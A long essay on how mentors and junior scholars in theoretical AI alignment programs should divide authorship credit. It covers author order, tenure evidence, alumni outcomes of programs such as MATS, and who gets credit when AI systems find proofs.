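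Juniors can waive authorship too, but they may feel they have little choice. A participant in the discussion that Goold started recalled that Herbert Robbins did most of the work on the book *What Is Mathematics?*, but Richard Courant left his name off it. Courant's friends told Robbins that by tradition only the main person's name appeared, but he fought to be added and succeeded. The story is secondhand, but it shows why a senior author shouldn't treat a junior's silence as consent.

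### Why do first and last place fit so badly?

Suppose the mentor proved the key lemma, and the two publish together in contribution order. If the scholar is listed first, readers will assume that the mentor only supervised. If the mentor is listed first, the scholar is listed last, which is usually the supervisor's position. Readers who know which of the two is senior may conclude that the scholar only assisted, even if the scholar spent the whole program on the proof.

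The convention assumes that the person who does most of the work also works out the details, while a more senior person guides them. In theoretical alignment, however, the mentor may have done the hardest mathematics in less time than the scholar needed for the rest. *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (2026) separates conceptual contributions, such as posing the problem and choosing definitions and a strategy, from producing lemmas, checking proofs formally, maintaining tools and explaining the result. A list of two names can hardly reflect all these kinds of work, and the paper argues that they need not correspond to author positions.

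Alphabetical order avoids ranking the mentor and the scholar, but the American Mathematical Society warns that people in other fields often misunderstand it, which sometimes harms young mathematicians. The German Research Foundation advises mathematicians who depart from alphabetical order to explain what their order means. In theoretical alignment, authors who keep to alphabetical order should also add a note explaining the order, as Bernstein does.

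If a venue insists on contribution order, the scholar should usually go first. Many readers know that a senior author listed last may have supplied the main idea, but few would guess that a junior author listed last wrote most of the proof. The mentor should go first, however, if they handed over a nearly complete draft, because putting the scholar first would exaggerate the scholar's contribution.

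## What does a result inside someone else's agenda do for a junior's career?

A scholar who proves a theorem in a mentor's agenda usually gains an early result and a mentor who can vouch for it. But readers tend to credit the better-known author, and few of them can judge a theorem that rests on one theorist's definitions. Almost no figures exist on theory scholars' later careers, so most of the evidence comes from other fields or from programs that mix theory with experiments.

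### How do readers divide credit on joint work?

In the 1960s Harriet Zuckerman interviewed Nobel laureates, and many told her that famous scientists get too much credit for joint work and unknown ones too little. The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have plenty. One laureate in medicine said that when a junior who has published only with a known name applies for a job, people ask, "How much is really his own contribution?"

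Leaving the senior name off the byline doesn't always help the junior. Another laureate said he notices the thanks to the senior person at the end of a paper and remembers the work as coming from that person's laboratory. Readers who know Kosoy might treat a scholar's solo post the same way when they see her name in the preface. A third laureate worried that a student's paper without his name might go unread. His worry was reasonable, since a study Merton cites found that any one chemist reads only about half of 1 percent of the articles in chemistry journals.

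The laureates also thought the harm was often temporary. If the junior later does good work independently, people revise their opinion of the earlier joint papers, and the old association may even help the new work gain acceptance. Merton relied on recollections and didn't measure credit, but he found the laureates believable because they were describing a bias that benefited them.

Economists have since measured how joint papers relate to tenure. In *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work*, Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues (2020) collected the CVs of 613 economists who came up for tenure at 35 leading American departments between 1985 and 2014. They compared people with similar publication records and counted solo and joint papers separately. For men, an additional solo paper was associated with a 9.5 percentage point increase in the chance of tenure, and an additional joint paper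 with a 7.4 point increase.

Joint papers helped these men much more than they would have if tenure committees had simply divided each paper's credit among its authors. Sarsons and colleagues point out that the credit given to male co-authors adds up to more than one whole paper, so a mentor's name on the byline needn't halve the scholar's credit. Nearly half of the average candidate's co-authors were full professors by the time of the tenure decision, so many of these economists had senior co-authors.

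The comparison with scholars is limited in an important way, though, because the average candidate had eight papers, three of them solo, so a committee could see what they had done alone. A scholar may have only one paper, written with the person who designed the agenda.

A made-up example shows why a careful reader would discount that one paper. Suppose 100 strong scholars and 100 average ones each work on a conjecture. Working alone, 60 of the strong scholars and 10 of the average ones would prove theirs. Someone who reads one of these 70 solo papers can be 86% confident that its author is strong. Now give every scholar a mentor who rescues half of the projects that would have failed. This adds 20 papers by strong scholars and 45 by average ones. Strong scholars have now written 80 of the 135 papers, so the reader's confidence falls to 59%, not far above the 50% they started with.

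But 135 scholars now have a theorem instead of 70. The strong scholars who didn't need rescuing lose out. If the paper or the mentor's reference made clear that they had found the proof themselves, the reader's confidence would return to 86%. For the rescued scholars, a clear account would lower it to 31%, so they have a reason to keep the account vague.

### Do surnames and gender change the answer?

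Surnames matter for careers in economics, where authors are usually listed alphabetically. *What's in a Surname?* (Einav and Yariv, 2006) studied faculty in the top 35 American economics departments. Those with surnames early in the alphabet were more likely to have tenure in the top ten departments and to be fellows of the Econometric Society. In the top five departments, each letter closer to the front raised the probability of tenure by about 1 percent, a figure quoted in *I should have changed my name to Aaron A. Aardvark* (2017). Einav and Yariv found no such pattern for tenure in psychology, where authors aren't normally listed alphabetically.

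The effect is probably weaker for a scholar and one mentor, because a citation of a two-author paper names both, while a citation of a paper with three or more authors often names only the first. Economists' behavior fits this explanation. According to *More on Aauthors and Aalphabetical placement*, economists with surnames late in the alphabet were less likely to join projects with four or five authors, but no less likely to write with one or two others. The effect on tenure also faded as Einav and Yariv included lower-ranked departments. Readers who mistake alphabetical order for contribution order would still misread a two-author theory paper.

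Gender made a larger difference in the tenure data. For women, an additional joint paper was associated with a 4.7 percentage point rise in the chance of tenure, compared with 15.5 points for a solo paper. If all the coauthors were men, the rise was 1.8 points. Among economists who had written all their papers jointly, about 37% of women and 72% of men got tenure, after adjusting for the number and quality of their papers.

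These figures alone can't rule out that the women had contributed less to their joint papers, so Sarsons and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, people took quizzes on topics stereotyped as male or female. Other participants saw either two people's separate scores or only their combined score, and predicted how each would do next time. When they saw only the combined score on a male-stereotyped quiz, they expected the woman to do worse than the man. In the second, the participants worked in hiring, and differences in the credit they gave came largely from their beliefs about how well men and women perform.

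Most people probably see mathematics as a male subject, so a woman who proves a male mentor's conjecture may face the same assumption. This strengthens the case for publishing alone when the mentor's contribution doesn't warrant authorship. But the evidence comes from economics departments, and nobody seems to have run a similar test with alignment employers.

Women also report more disagreements than men about who should be an author, and feel less comfortable discussing the question. *Women's and Men's Authorship Experiences* (Banks, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,565 researchers in 12 countries, about 38% of them PhD students, postdocs or others early in their careers. Both gaps were 0.29 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average woman reported more disagreement than about 61% of men.

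The gaps are modest and varied considerably between the 46 samples. The survey also can't show who was right in any disagreement. But only 12% of researchers told Banks and colleagues that their teams always outlined project roles at the start, so many juniors have to raise the subject later. In *Academic Authorship Confronts Ghosts, Gifts and Gender* (2026), Mary Hausfeld, who co-authored the survey, explains that this is hard because juniors depend on supervisors for funding and future opportunities, and may fear a reputation for being "difficult to work with".

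### What has happened to the programs' alumni?

The newest publication figures for MATS cover its fifth to ninth cohorts. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* lists each person under the last phase they took part in, so those who stopped after the main program are listed separately from those who went on to the extension.

| Cohort | Published, main program only | Published, with extension |
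|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 |
| 6 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 |
| 7 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 |
| 8 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 |
| 9 | 12 of 87 | not listed |

In cohorts 5 to 8, 59% of those who left after the main program and 75% of those who took the extension had at least one publication. The extension gives people time to finish, but it also selects those with strong projects and a mentor's endorsement, so the gap overstates the effect of the extra months. The figure for cohort 9 is low mostly because its members had had only about six months to publish.

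Mentors forecast that 77% of the scholars they assessed in the fifth cohort could write a first-author paper for a top conference. Of the 51 people listed under that cohort or its extension, 33 (65%) have since published something, but this count includes any author position and isn't limited to top conferences.

MATS also surveyed its alumni in late 2025. Among the 106 respondents whom MATS could match to a cohort, about 64% reported a publication since the program, 33% a paper at a top conference and 46% some funding. These figures may be too high, because people who are doing well are more likely to answer such a survey, but the funding figure could instead be too low, because MATS counted a blank answer as a no. The survey's employment figures are harder to believe, since they show 94% of one group of 18 people working for AI safety organizations and 100% working for leading AI laboratories.

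MATS's own totals are clearer about jobs, though they cover the whole program. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reported that about 80% of alumni were working directly in AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. MATS has since given the same percentages for people who finished before 2025, a group that excludes recent fellows who may still be looking for work.

The first few months after the program can be uncertain. In a smaller follow-up, five months after the spring 2024 extension, MATS heard from 18 former participants. Six were doing independent research, four were pursuing PhDs and three had no job. Independent researchers usually need grants, so being counted as employed doesn't mean their position is secure.

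None of these figures separate theory from empirical work. Even the number of theory fellows is unclear, because applicants can choose several tracks. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 36 of the 687 people who chose theory for summer 2026 received offers, as did 107 of the 1,683 who chose empirical research. MATS made 126 offers in total, so at least 17 of the 36 had also chosen empirical research.

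Theory scholars probably publish less than these averages suggest. MATS's tracker counts papers, but the three pieces by Kosoy's scholars discussed earlier all began as forum posts, and one later became a preprint. A scholar who wrote only a forum post might therefore count as unpublished even after completing the project the mentor asked for.

PIBBSS reported no overall rates for its 2024 fellowship, but it described each of the twelve fellows' projects. Two were clearly mathematical. Magdalena Wache developed a formal theory of causes at different levels of detail and produced a full paper. Yevgeny Liokumovich derived further terms in a formula from statistical learning theory. He was already an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Some juniors in alignment programs are, like him, established mathematicians elsewhere, and their next job may depend little on the fellowship.

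### What are the risks of working in one person's agenda?

Very few people may be able to judge the result. To assess a theorem about infra-Bayesian agents, a reader has to learn what those agents are and decide whether the definition is a good one. A mathematician outside the agenda could check the proof without being able to tell whether the theorem matters. The mentor is best placed to explain its importance, but also has a stake in the agenda's success.

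A mentor's reference carries unusual weight for a scholar with one project in a small agenda, who may have nobody else to ask. An economist who disagrees with one co-author can point to papers with others and ask several professors for letters. Relying on the mentor would be particularly awkward for a scholar who had come to doubt the agenda, since they would need a reference from the person whose ideas they were rejecting. The risk is smaller at ARC, where scholars may work with several mentors.

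A reference may also be less precise than it looks. MATS (2026) analyzed mentors' ratings of fellows on four qualities and found that a single factor, which it describes as "overall quality", explained 60–70% of the variation. MATS suspects a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression influences every rating, though good researchers may also just be good at all four. If there is a halo effect, a mentor who liked working with a fellow might praise their originality without having seen much of it, while a quiet fellow who proved a brilliant lemma could get a lukewarm letter.

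The work may also remain unpublished. When Kosoy invited applications in late 2023, she linked to three examples of work by her scholars from the winter 2022 cohort and said the most impressive example was missing because it was "still unpublished". The scholar who produced it therefore had less to show strangers than scholars whose work Kosoy rated lower.

Publication delays can easily happen in theoretical work. An incomplete proof may be hard to publish even if the difficult part is finished, and a mentor may want to settle the definitions before anyone writes them up. The delay usually hurts the scholar more, because someone applying for jobs needs the paper sooner than a mentor who already has a public agenda.

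A lack of funding can also cost juniors opportunities. Kosoy planned a program for summer 2025, with a stipend, weekly calls and a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. Outstanding participants would be "prime candidates" for further grants or positions that she would be trying to create. She canceled the program because she couldn't fund it, and directed people to PIBBSS instead. She had already postponed an internship in Israel indefinitely because of the war.

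The canceled program would have trained scholars for jobs that didn't exist yet. If one funder pays for the mentor, the program and the positions afterwards, all three can disappear together. The scholar would keep the theorem, but months spent learning specialized definitions are less useful if nobody funds more work on them. Scholars should ask early on whether there is money for a follow-up post, and how long it will last.

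### What does the scholar gain?

A mentor can save a junior researcher months of looking for a problem. A good problem has to be unsolved, important enough that someone will read the answer, and small enough to finish. Even Gallian, after decades of choosing problems for students, has to discard about half. For her canceled program, Kosoy listed nine possible topics, including string machines and agents that reason about their own thinking. A newcomer would have struggled to come up with most of them, let alone guess which were ready to work on.

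The scholar also learns what good questions look like from someone who has been asking them for years. As AI systems take over more of the proofs, this may become more valuable than skill at proving things. Respondents to the alumni survey named research or technical skill more often than any other benefit, with 32 mentions.

Early results are easier to get inside someone else's agenda, because the definitions and some of the basic theorems already exist. In the example of 200 scholars, mentors nearly doubled the number who finished with a theorem, and raised an average scholar's chance from 10% to 55%. Even a discounted joint paper is worth more than an unfinished solo one. The joint paper can also lead to a second result, because a scholar who has learned the definitions can start the next problem immediately, and may be one of very few people who can.

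The mentor's name also brings readers. Merton's laureates feared that nobody would read their students' papers without it, and a post about string machines by an unknown mathematician would probably have found few readers alone. If the scholar later proves something independently, they may get more credit for the first paper too. This makes the second project particularly valuable, more so if the scholar chooses the question.

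The detail in a reference matters more than the fame of the person who signs it. A mentor who has met a scholar every week knows which ideas failed, how the scholar reacted and who repaired the proof, and no paper contains all of that. In the survey of MATS alumni, 21 respondents named a mentor's reference as one of the ways the program had helped them, while 30 named a stronger résumé and 24 named professional connections.

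For some scholars, the agenda leads directly to a job. In the same late-2023 announcement, Kosoy reported that one of her winter 2022 scholars had got a long-term position working on the learning-theoretic agenda. She didn't say whether this scholar had written the unpublished work. In a small research group, the person hiring may have read a result long before it is public, so a scholar can be hired without a published paper. A participant in PIBBSS's 2024 fellowship received an informal offer of a university postdoc, and PIBBSS attributed the offer directly to the fellowship. He had worked on safety guarantees for AI agents, so he had something to show academics outside alignment.

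These are individual successes, which organizations report more readily than failures. They show that work in someone else's agenda can lead to both kinds of job, but not how often it does, or how many theory scholars returned to their previous field with a result nobody there could use.

### What do universities, alignment organizations and funders look for?

Universities rely heavily on published papers. In the tenure decisions that Sarsons and colleagues studied, getting tenure correlated with the number of papers, the standing of the journals and citations. Hiring a postdoc is less formal, but most committees will still want a paper that an expert in the field can recognize as good. A forum post can help if a letter explains it. Without a letter, a mathematics department may not know how to judge the post, and a COLT paper would be much easier to assess.

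Alignment organizations can more often assess the work directly or ask someone who has worked with the applicant. Small groups have few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they probably value evidence that a scholar can work independently a great deal. Their hiring decisions are private and hard to study, but MATS's admissions are a partial substitute because former fellows and hiring organizations belong to the same small community.

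MATS asked applicants for summer 2026 to list up to two references and, in *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, sorted these by the referee's workplace. References from AI safety organizations were most strongly associated with success in selection. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that such references were only modestly associated with how mentors later rated fellows, and the association mostly disappeared once MATS took the rest of the application into account. That test used just one cohort. So a reference from a theorist in the field may help a junior get opportunities somewhat more reliably than it predicts good work.

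Across cohorts, an applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal of how mentors would later rate them, but all the application data together explained only 8% to 34% of the differences in ratings, depending on the cohort. So an organization has good reason to prefer someone it has already seen at work, and an alignment program gives scholars a chance to be seen working. Kosoy likewise thought a strong candidate for her 2025 program would have at least one publication, preprint or similar work.

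Grantmakers pay for future work, so they also want to see a convincing plan. For the spring 2024 extension, scholars needed their mentor's endorsement, a research plan that MATS alumni and other reviewers rated highly, and their own funding, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. Of the 50 applicants, 36 got in. A finished theorem supports such a plan by showing that the scholar can do the work, but a funder who doubts the agenda may still decline to fund more research on it.

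These three audiences would judge the same result differently. Suppose a scholar proves a useful lemma for Kosoy's theory and publishes it only as a post. Kosoy may see at once that it removes an obstacle and recommend the scholar for a position. A grantmaker might fund the next step on her recommendation. A university might see a short post and no publications. A scholar who wants to keep an academic career possible should plan for a paper from the start, even if the mentor needs only the post.

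### How can a result make sense outside the agenda?

The simplest way to make a junior's result valuable outside the agenda is to state the theorem in terms that an existing field already uses. A specialist in automata can check the growth bounds in Cataltepe and Kosoy's preprint, and find them interesting, without having a view on AI risk. Learning theorists could likewise compare the bounds in Appel and Kosoy's paper about regret with the ones they already had.

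A project like *Infra-Bayesian haggling* is harder to explain outside alignment. A game theorist would want to know how its conjectures differ from the folk theorems, which describe how patient players can sustain cooperation in repeated games. A page answering that question might do more for the junior researcher's reputation outside alignment than another lemma. Writing it would also test the work, since the researcher should find out before applying for jobs whether an old theorem already covers the case.

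Rewriting a post this way usually takes longer than a twelve-week program allows, because the new version needs full definitions, a survey of related results and a reason to care that doesn't depend on the agenda. The extension is a good time to do it, as is a PhD if the scholar is returning to one. Mentors can help by accepting a slightly narrower theorem that outsiders will understand, instead of asking for one more result that matters only within the agenda.

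A scholar also needs someone besides the mentor who can judge the work. Conference reviewers are outsiders, but their reports are usually anonymous and can't serve as references. A better option is to send the draft to one or two researchers in the nearest established field and offer to explain it, or to give a talk in their seminar. If one of them understands the proof well enough to write a letter, a hiring committee will have an opinion from someone who didn't choose the problem and has nothing to gain from the agenda's success.

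## Who gets the credit when an AI system finds the proof?

Until recently, a mentor with a conjecture needed either a scholar's help or a lot of free time to find a proof. In 2026, AI systems began to prove hard open conjectures, including some famous ones. A mentor may now get a proof from a model without involving a scholar. A scholar may also use a model to get a proof they don't understand.

This weakens Jaffe and Quinn's case for favoring the prover, since a model needs no reward to do the work.

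Scholars could also lose the experience of solving the problem. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen looks back on a question about quantum games that he fell in love with as a graduate student. He partly answered it in 2016, and OpenAI has since settled it. He writes that he learned from the question that he could solve hard problems. GPT-5.5 had made little progress when he tried it on the question about a month before he received OpenAI's proof. So a mentor who finds in the first week that no model can prove a conjecture can't assume that models will still be unable to prove it by the tenth week.

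Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, warned that OpenAI's mass release of AI-generated proofs in October could discourage young researchers, as IBTimes UK reported in *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research Field* (2026).

The two clearest cases of disputed or divided credit come from algorithms and physics, so applying them to alignment programs takes some inference.

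### An algorithm nobody asked for

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and for decades nobody could improve on it much. Many computer scientists came to assume no method could lower the exponent. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which takes about *n*³ steps.

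Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the first improvement saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors, but under the hypothesis the exponent could not be lowered at all.

The algorithm computes selected entries of a very large table, the product of two thin matrices. Don Coppersmith's 1982 method fills in the whole table in slightly more than one step per entry. The new algorithm skips the steps used only for unwanted entries, so it takes less than one step per entry. Other researchers had already shown how to turn 3SUM and the shortest-path problem into this table problem, to argue that the table problem was hard. With the new algorithm, the same conversions gave faster algorithms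 for all the problems connected to it.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams use their abstract and a closing statement to explain who did what. An Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model developed the algorithm instead, in a session with 16 million tokens (word fragments) of output and no human input. In September Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two computer scientists under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation.

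They simplified the algorithm, extended it to answer queries that arrive one at a time, and replaced part of the argument with known results. After they finished writing, Anthropic used an internal model to verify the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

Only the two humans are on the byline, in alphabetical order, and they take full responsibility for the paper. The abstract credits Claude with the discovery. But *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), which appeared the same month, cites the result under the two human names alone. Citations leave out the abstract's credit to Claude, just as they leave out a preface that credits a mentor.

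The two computer scientists had tried similar approaches with other algebraic formulas, without success. Vassilevska Williams had also suggested the approach to her students, and one of them, Shyan Akmal, wrote up his failed attempts in 2023. She later gave his notes and Coppersmith's paper to two public Claude models. Each refuted a related set of conjectures in under half an hour, and a second prompt gave the algorithm needed for 3SUM. Without the notes, neither model completed the first step in three tries.

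This was a small test, with one run per model using the notes, and by then she knew which paper to attach. Still, it suggests that a junior researcher's failed attempt can contain the idea a model needs. If a mentor gives a scholar's notes to a model and the model produces a proof using the approach in those notes, the scholar has contributed about as much as a mentor who supplies a proof sketch. The mentor should offer authorship even if the scholar left the program months ago.

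### A valid proof of too weak a theorem

Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In 2026 OpenAI produced a formal proof that the theory exists as a precise mathematical object. Five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the proof. One of them was Arthur Jaffe, Quinn's co-author in the debate over conjectures and proofs.

Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can determine whether a formal proof is valid, but the hard part is checking that the theorem it proves is the one announced. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed.

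A formal statement can differ from the intended theorem, as in the example of an agent with *N* advisers, one of whom is never wrong. The theorem is that a single agent makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes, whatever the advisers say and whatever the right answers are. Suppose a researcher instead formalizes the claim that for any advice and any answers, some agent makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes. That is trivially true, because one possible agent happens to follow the perfect adviser from the start and never makes a mistake. Lean would accept the proof, but the proof wouldn't show how an agent can learn which adviser to trust.

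The committee accepted OpenAI's result but found that the earlier work it builds on was "not properly credited". Proof checkers can't detect missing credit. A model working on an alignment agenda could easily make the same omission, for example by reusing a lemma from a former scholar's forum post without citing it. The mentor is probably the only person who would notice, so a mentor should check an AI-written proof for missing citations as well as errors.

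Scientific American reported that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had originally developed the approach OpenAI's AI used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They were much like a mentor whose agenda someone else completes, except that they had not asked for the help.

### Can an AI system be an author?

Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises them on research conduct. The committee holds that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work, as Fortnow explains in *Authorship in the AI Age*. The medical editors' accountability condition supports the same conclusion.

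*Quick clarification on authorship* quotes a statement in which OpenAI argues that "claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system" would misrepresent how people and the system contributed. If that is right and an AI system can't be an author either, nobody qualifies as the author of such a proof.

AI companies have dealt with this by naming themselves as the author. OpenAI is the only listed author of its paper on a famous geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. When a blog post named the employees who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result. Fortnow agreed with him about that paper but expected harder cases to follow.

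An anonymous Belgian researcher criticized the same practice of naming only a company as author in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026). With only "OPENAI" on the title page, readers can't tell where the strategy came from or what the company's researchers and the AI agents each did. That is a good reason for training programs not to copy the practice, and a MATS scholar would also gain almost nothing from a theorem credited only to "MATS".

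Anthropic also listed itself as the author of *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which refuted a central assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is. An internal model found the core algorithm with no human input. Anthropic researchers worked with Claude to improve the presentation, but none of them is on the byline. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also improved the presentation of a model's result, and they are the only authors listed on their paper, though they extended the mathematics as well.

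Citations of the 3-SAT paper are inconsistent too. Its web page names Anthropic as the author, but *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) lists the author as "Claude (Anthropic)". So a reference list can name a model as an author even if a publisher would not allow it on a byline.

Disclosure gives readers more information than any of these bylines. The 3-SAT paper's page on Hexagon, a site for research papers, labels the text as mostly AI-generated and human understanding of the paper as "some parts". A scholar would probably not want that second label on a solo paper, since it would undermine a claim to independent work.

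*Preprocessed 3SUM* (2026) discloses its use of AI in a way that scholars could imitate. The authors report that they asked ChatGPT for a more efficient way to convert real numbers to integers without losing any 3SUM solutions. It suggested a general approach using linear algebra but didn't analyze the running time. The authors then developed the remaining tools and the full algorithm without AI. They also name the model that helped them draft the introduction and review the technical sections. ChatGPT's role in the research was roughly that of a mentor who suggests an approach and leaves the scholar to develop it.

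### What can a scholar still earn credit for?

Suppose a mentor conjectures the log₂ *N* bound, and a scholar gives the conjecture to a model. The model returns a proof, and the scholar rewrites it so others can follow it. The byline depends on which part of this work deserves credit.

If choosing the statement matters most, the mentor should publish alone and thank the scholar. The scholar would become a co-author if they corrected the statement, for example by noticing that the formal version was trivially true. Alignment theorists probably have more of this work to do than researchers in older fields, because many of their claims are still vague, as Kosoy found with the haggling post. The 3SUM hypothesis, by contrast, had been precise for decades.

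Models can also suggest statements to prove. In a forum for Lean users, Roberts (2026) quoted a physics preprint in which GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the key formula and another OpenAI model proved it. The physicists then checked the solution by hand, and they could also test the formula against known physical principles. But it is much harder to test whether a definition of trust between agents captures what people care about, so human judgment about definitions may stay valuable for longer.

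If explaining the proof matters most, the scholar should be the author, the abstract should credit the model, and the theorem's heading should credit the mentor's conjecture. The mentor would join the byline only by contributing to the explanation or the mathematics. This view is close to Thurston's and has some support in practice. Mathematicians verified OpenAI's Erdős proof in a separate companion paper, as MIRI describes in *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), so people who explain a result can publish their own paper.

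But explaining an AI's proof often earns nothing. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) protested against a Caltech event where participants would try to solve open problems by prompting models. According to the letter, AI companies announce results that mathematicians must then verify and explain, or sometimes discredit, without pay or credit. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) likewise called OpenAI's release of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a prominent paper explaining an AI's proof, but they were established experts and the problem was famous. A scholar who explains a lemma in a small research agenda will have far fewer readers.

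Models are also getting better at explaining. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used Claude to help with writing, figures and checking details. So a clear paper is no longer strong evidence that its author understands the proof. A scholar can show their understanding more convincingly by giving a talk and answering questions, or by finding a simpler argument.

If directing the system matters most, the scholar who ran the session should be an author. This argument is strongest when the search needs mathematical skill. In July Levent Alpöge, a Harvard mathematician who works for Anthropic, used its Fable model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an almost 90-year-old claim about polynomials. In The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, another mathematician warned that this took more than a one-line prompt and that such a search requires real insight. According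 to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, Alpöge thanked the friend who asked about the problem and the model.

In the 3SUM and 3-SAT cases, however, the models worked without any human input. Directing a system can therefore mean anything from supplying the main idea to simply starting the system, and only supplying the main idea deserves authorship. A scholar who suggests following the majority and counting the advisers who have never been wrong has given the model a proof sketch, while one who pastes in the mentor's conjecture has done very little. Readers can't tell from the finished proof how much the scholar contributed, so the scholar should keep the full conversation with the model.

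In the example, the mentor supplied a precise conjecture and the scholar made the proof understandable, but neither found it. If the mentor had already published the conjecture, the scholar should normally publish alone, provided the explanation adds something to what the model wrote. If the conjecture was unpublished, a joint paper is fairer, because the conjecture makes up a larger share of the human contribution when a model finds the proof. Either way, the abstract should say that a model found it.

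A scholar who can't explain the proof shouldn't be an author, since nobody can take responsibility for an argument they don't understand. The same standard applies to a mentor who gets the proof directly from a model. A mentor who is too busy to work through the proof might still need a scholar to understand it, even though the scholar no longer has to find it.

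## What should mentor and scholar settle, and when?

A mentor and a scholar will find it easier to agree on authorship before they know whose idea will matter most. MIT advises supervisors to discuss authorship before a project begins, keep notes on who does what, and confirm the author list before submission. It also suggests a short written agreement that people can update, and recommends a template from the University of North Carolina at Charlotte.

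UNC Charlotte's *Authorship Agreement* is a short form with spaces for the criteria the group will follow, possible venues, each person's tentative position and tasks, and the stages at which they will revisit the plan. "Undetermined" is an acceptable answer. Everyone signs, but the agreement isn't binding.

### Before the program starts

A mentor can announce some terms before there is a problem to work on. If a mentor always lists authors alphabetically and says so when inviting applications, a scholar who needs a first-author paper and has a surname late in the alphabet can choose another stream. Alphabetical order has a drawback even when everyone expects it. Among more than 3,000 doctoral students, postdocs and assistant professors in American biology, economics, physics and psychology departments, it was associated with seeing the process as fairer but the resulting distribution of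 credit as less fair.

The mentor and scholar also need to agree on what would make the mentor an author. If they agree that only proving a lemma or providing a sketch that the scholar follows closely would count, the scholar may publish alone in every other case without asking. A mentor who would also expect authorship for an unpublished conjecture should tell the scholar when they make this agreement, or post the conjecture first.

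Bird and colleagues recommend discussing hypothetical cases. The mentor could use the theorem about *N* advisers and ask, "If I gave you the lemma and you did the rest, would you expect my name on the paper?" Handing over a list of criteria isn't enough, because students taught the medical editors' criteria decided authorship dilemmas no differently from students who hadn't been.

Such a conversation can reveal that mentor and scholar are used to different authorship norms. In *Interventions to Support Healthy Authorship Practices in Research Teams*, Demeter describes a student who used the Charlotte form with an adviser from another discipline. The adviser thought the student should consider publishing dissertation work alone, which was unusual in the student's own field. A mathematician mentoring someone from machine learning could easily have the same misunderstanding.

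### When they choose the problem

A scholar who joins a mentor's agenda may see unpublished drafts, lemmas and half-formed conjectures. The two should list the ones the project will need and decide how the scholar may use them. Permission to use the mentor's lemma in a proof, for example, doesn't obviously cover including it in a paper, presenting it in a job talk, or giving it to an AI model.

The worst outcome for the scholar is to finish a theorem that depends on a lemma the mentor isn't ready to release. The mentor and scholar can avoid this by agreeing on a deadline, such as the symposium. If the mentor hasn't posted the lemma by then, the scholar may include its proof in the paper, credited to the mentor. They need similar terms for the scholar's own notes, which the mentor may want to pass to next year's scholar.

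In psychology, *Balancing Needs in Publishing With Undergraduate and Graduate Students* describes a mentoring agreement that specifies who owns the data, lets either side end the arrangement, and has the student acknowledge that neither publication nor a job is guaranteed. A scholar working on a conjecture that may be false should probably hear the same warning.

When a topic comes out of conversation, as it often does with Demski, there may be no notes to list. Bird and colleagues recommend following up an informal discussion in writing, because people remember different parts of it. An email that evening might record that the mentor proposed the definition, the scholar noticed the special case, and neither is sure who first suggested the general theorem. Recording that uncertainty may prevent an argument a year later.

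They should also list everything they expect to publish and decide authorship separately for each item, because a forum post and the preprint that follows it can have different authors, as they did in Cataltepe's project. The UK Research Integrity Office's *Template Authorship Strategy Agreement* includes such a list, and the Charlotte form is meant for one publication at a time.

### When a proof appears

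The scholar will usually write out the proof and the mentor will check it. But a mentor who supplied the sketch may read the argument they expected instead of the one written, so someone who hasn't seen the sketch should check the proof too. Checking alone doesn't make that reader an author, but if they repair a serious gap, the mentor and scholar should reconsider the author list. Bird and colleagues note that some groups circulate a revised draft list whenever people join or leave.

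One person should write the first draft. Under the German Research Foundation's guideline in *Author order in mathematics*, authors normally settle the order of names by the drafting stage.

The next decision is where the paper goes, and universities disagree about how much control a supervisor should have. MIT notes that in many disciplines the supervisor makes the final decision on timing and venue. With limited exceptions, it doesn't want manuscripts posted on public platforms without the supervisor's knowledge and approval. The German guideline protects the junior more, since researchers need good grounds to refuse consent to publication and must justify a refusal with "verifiable criticism of data, methods or results".

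Under the German rule, a mentor could delay a paper because of a gap in the proof, but not to find more elegant definitions. MIT's approach makes sense in a laboratory where the supervisor answers for the funding and the data, but it is harder to defend for a scholar's solo post about a theorem. A reasonable compromise is to give the mentor three weeks to comment, after which the scholar may post unless the mentor has identified an error.

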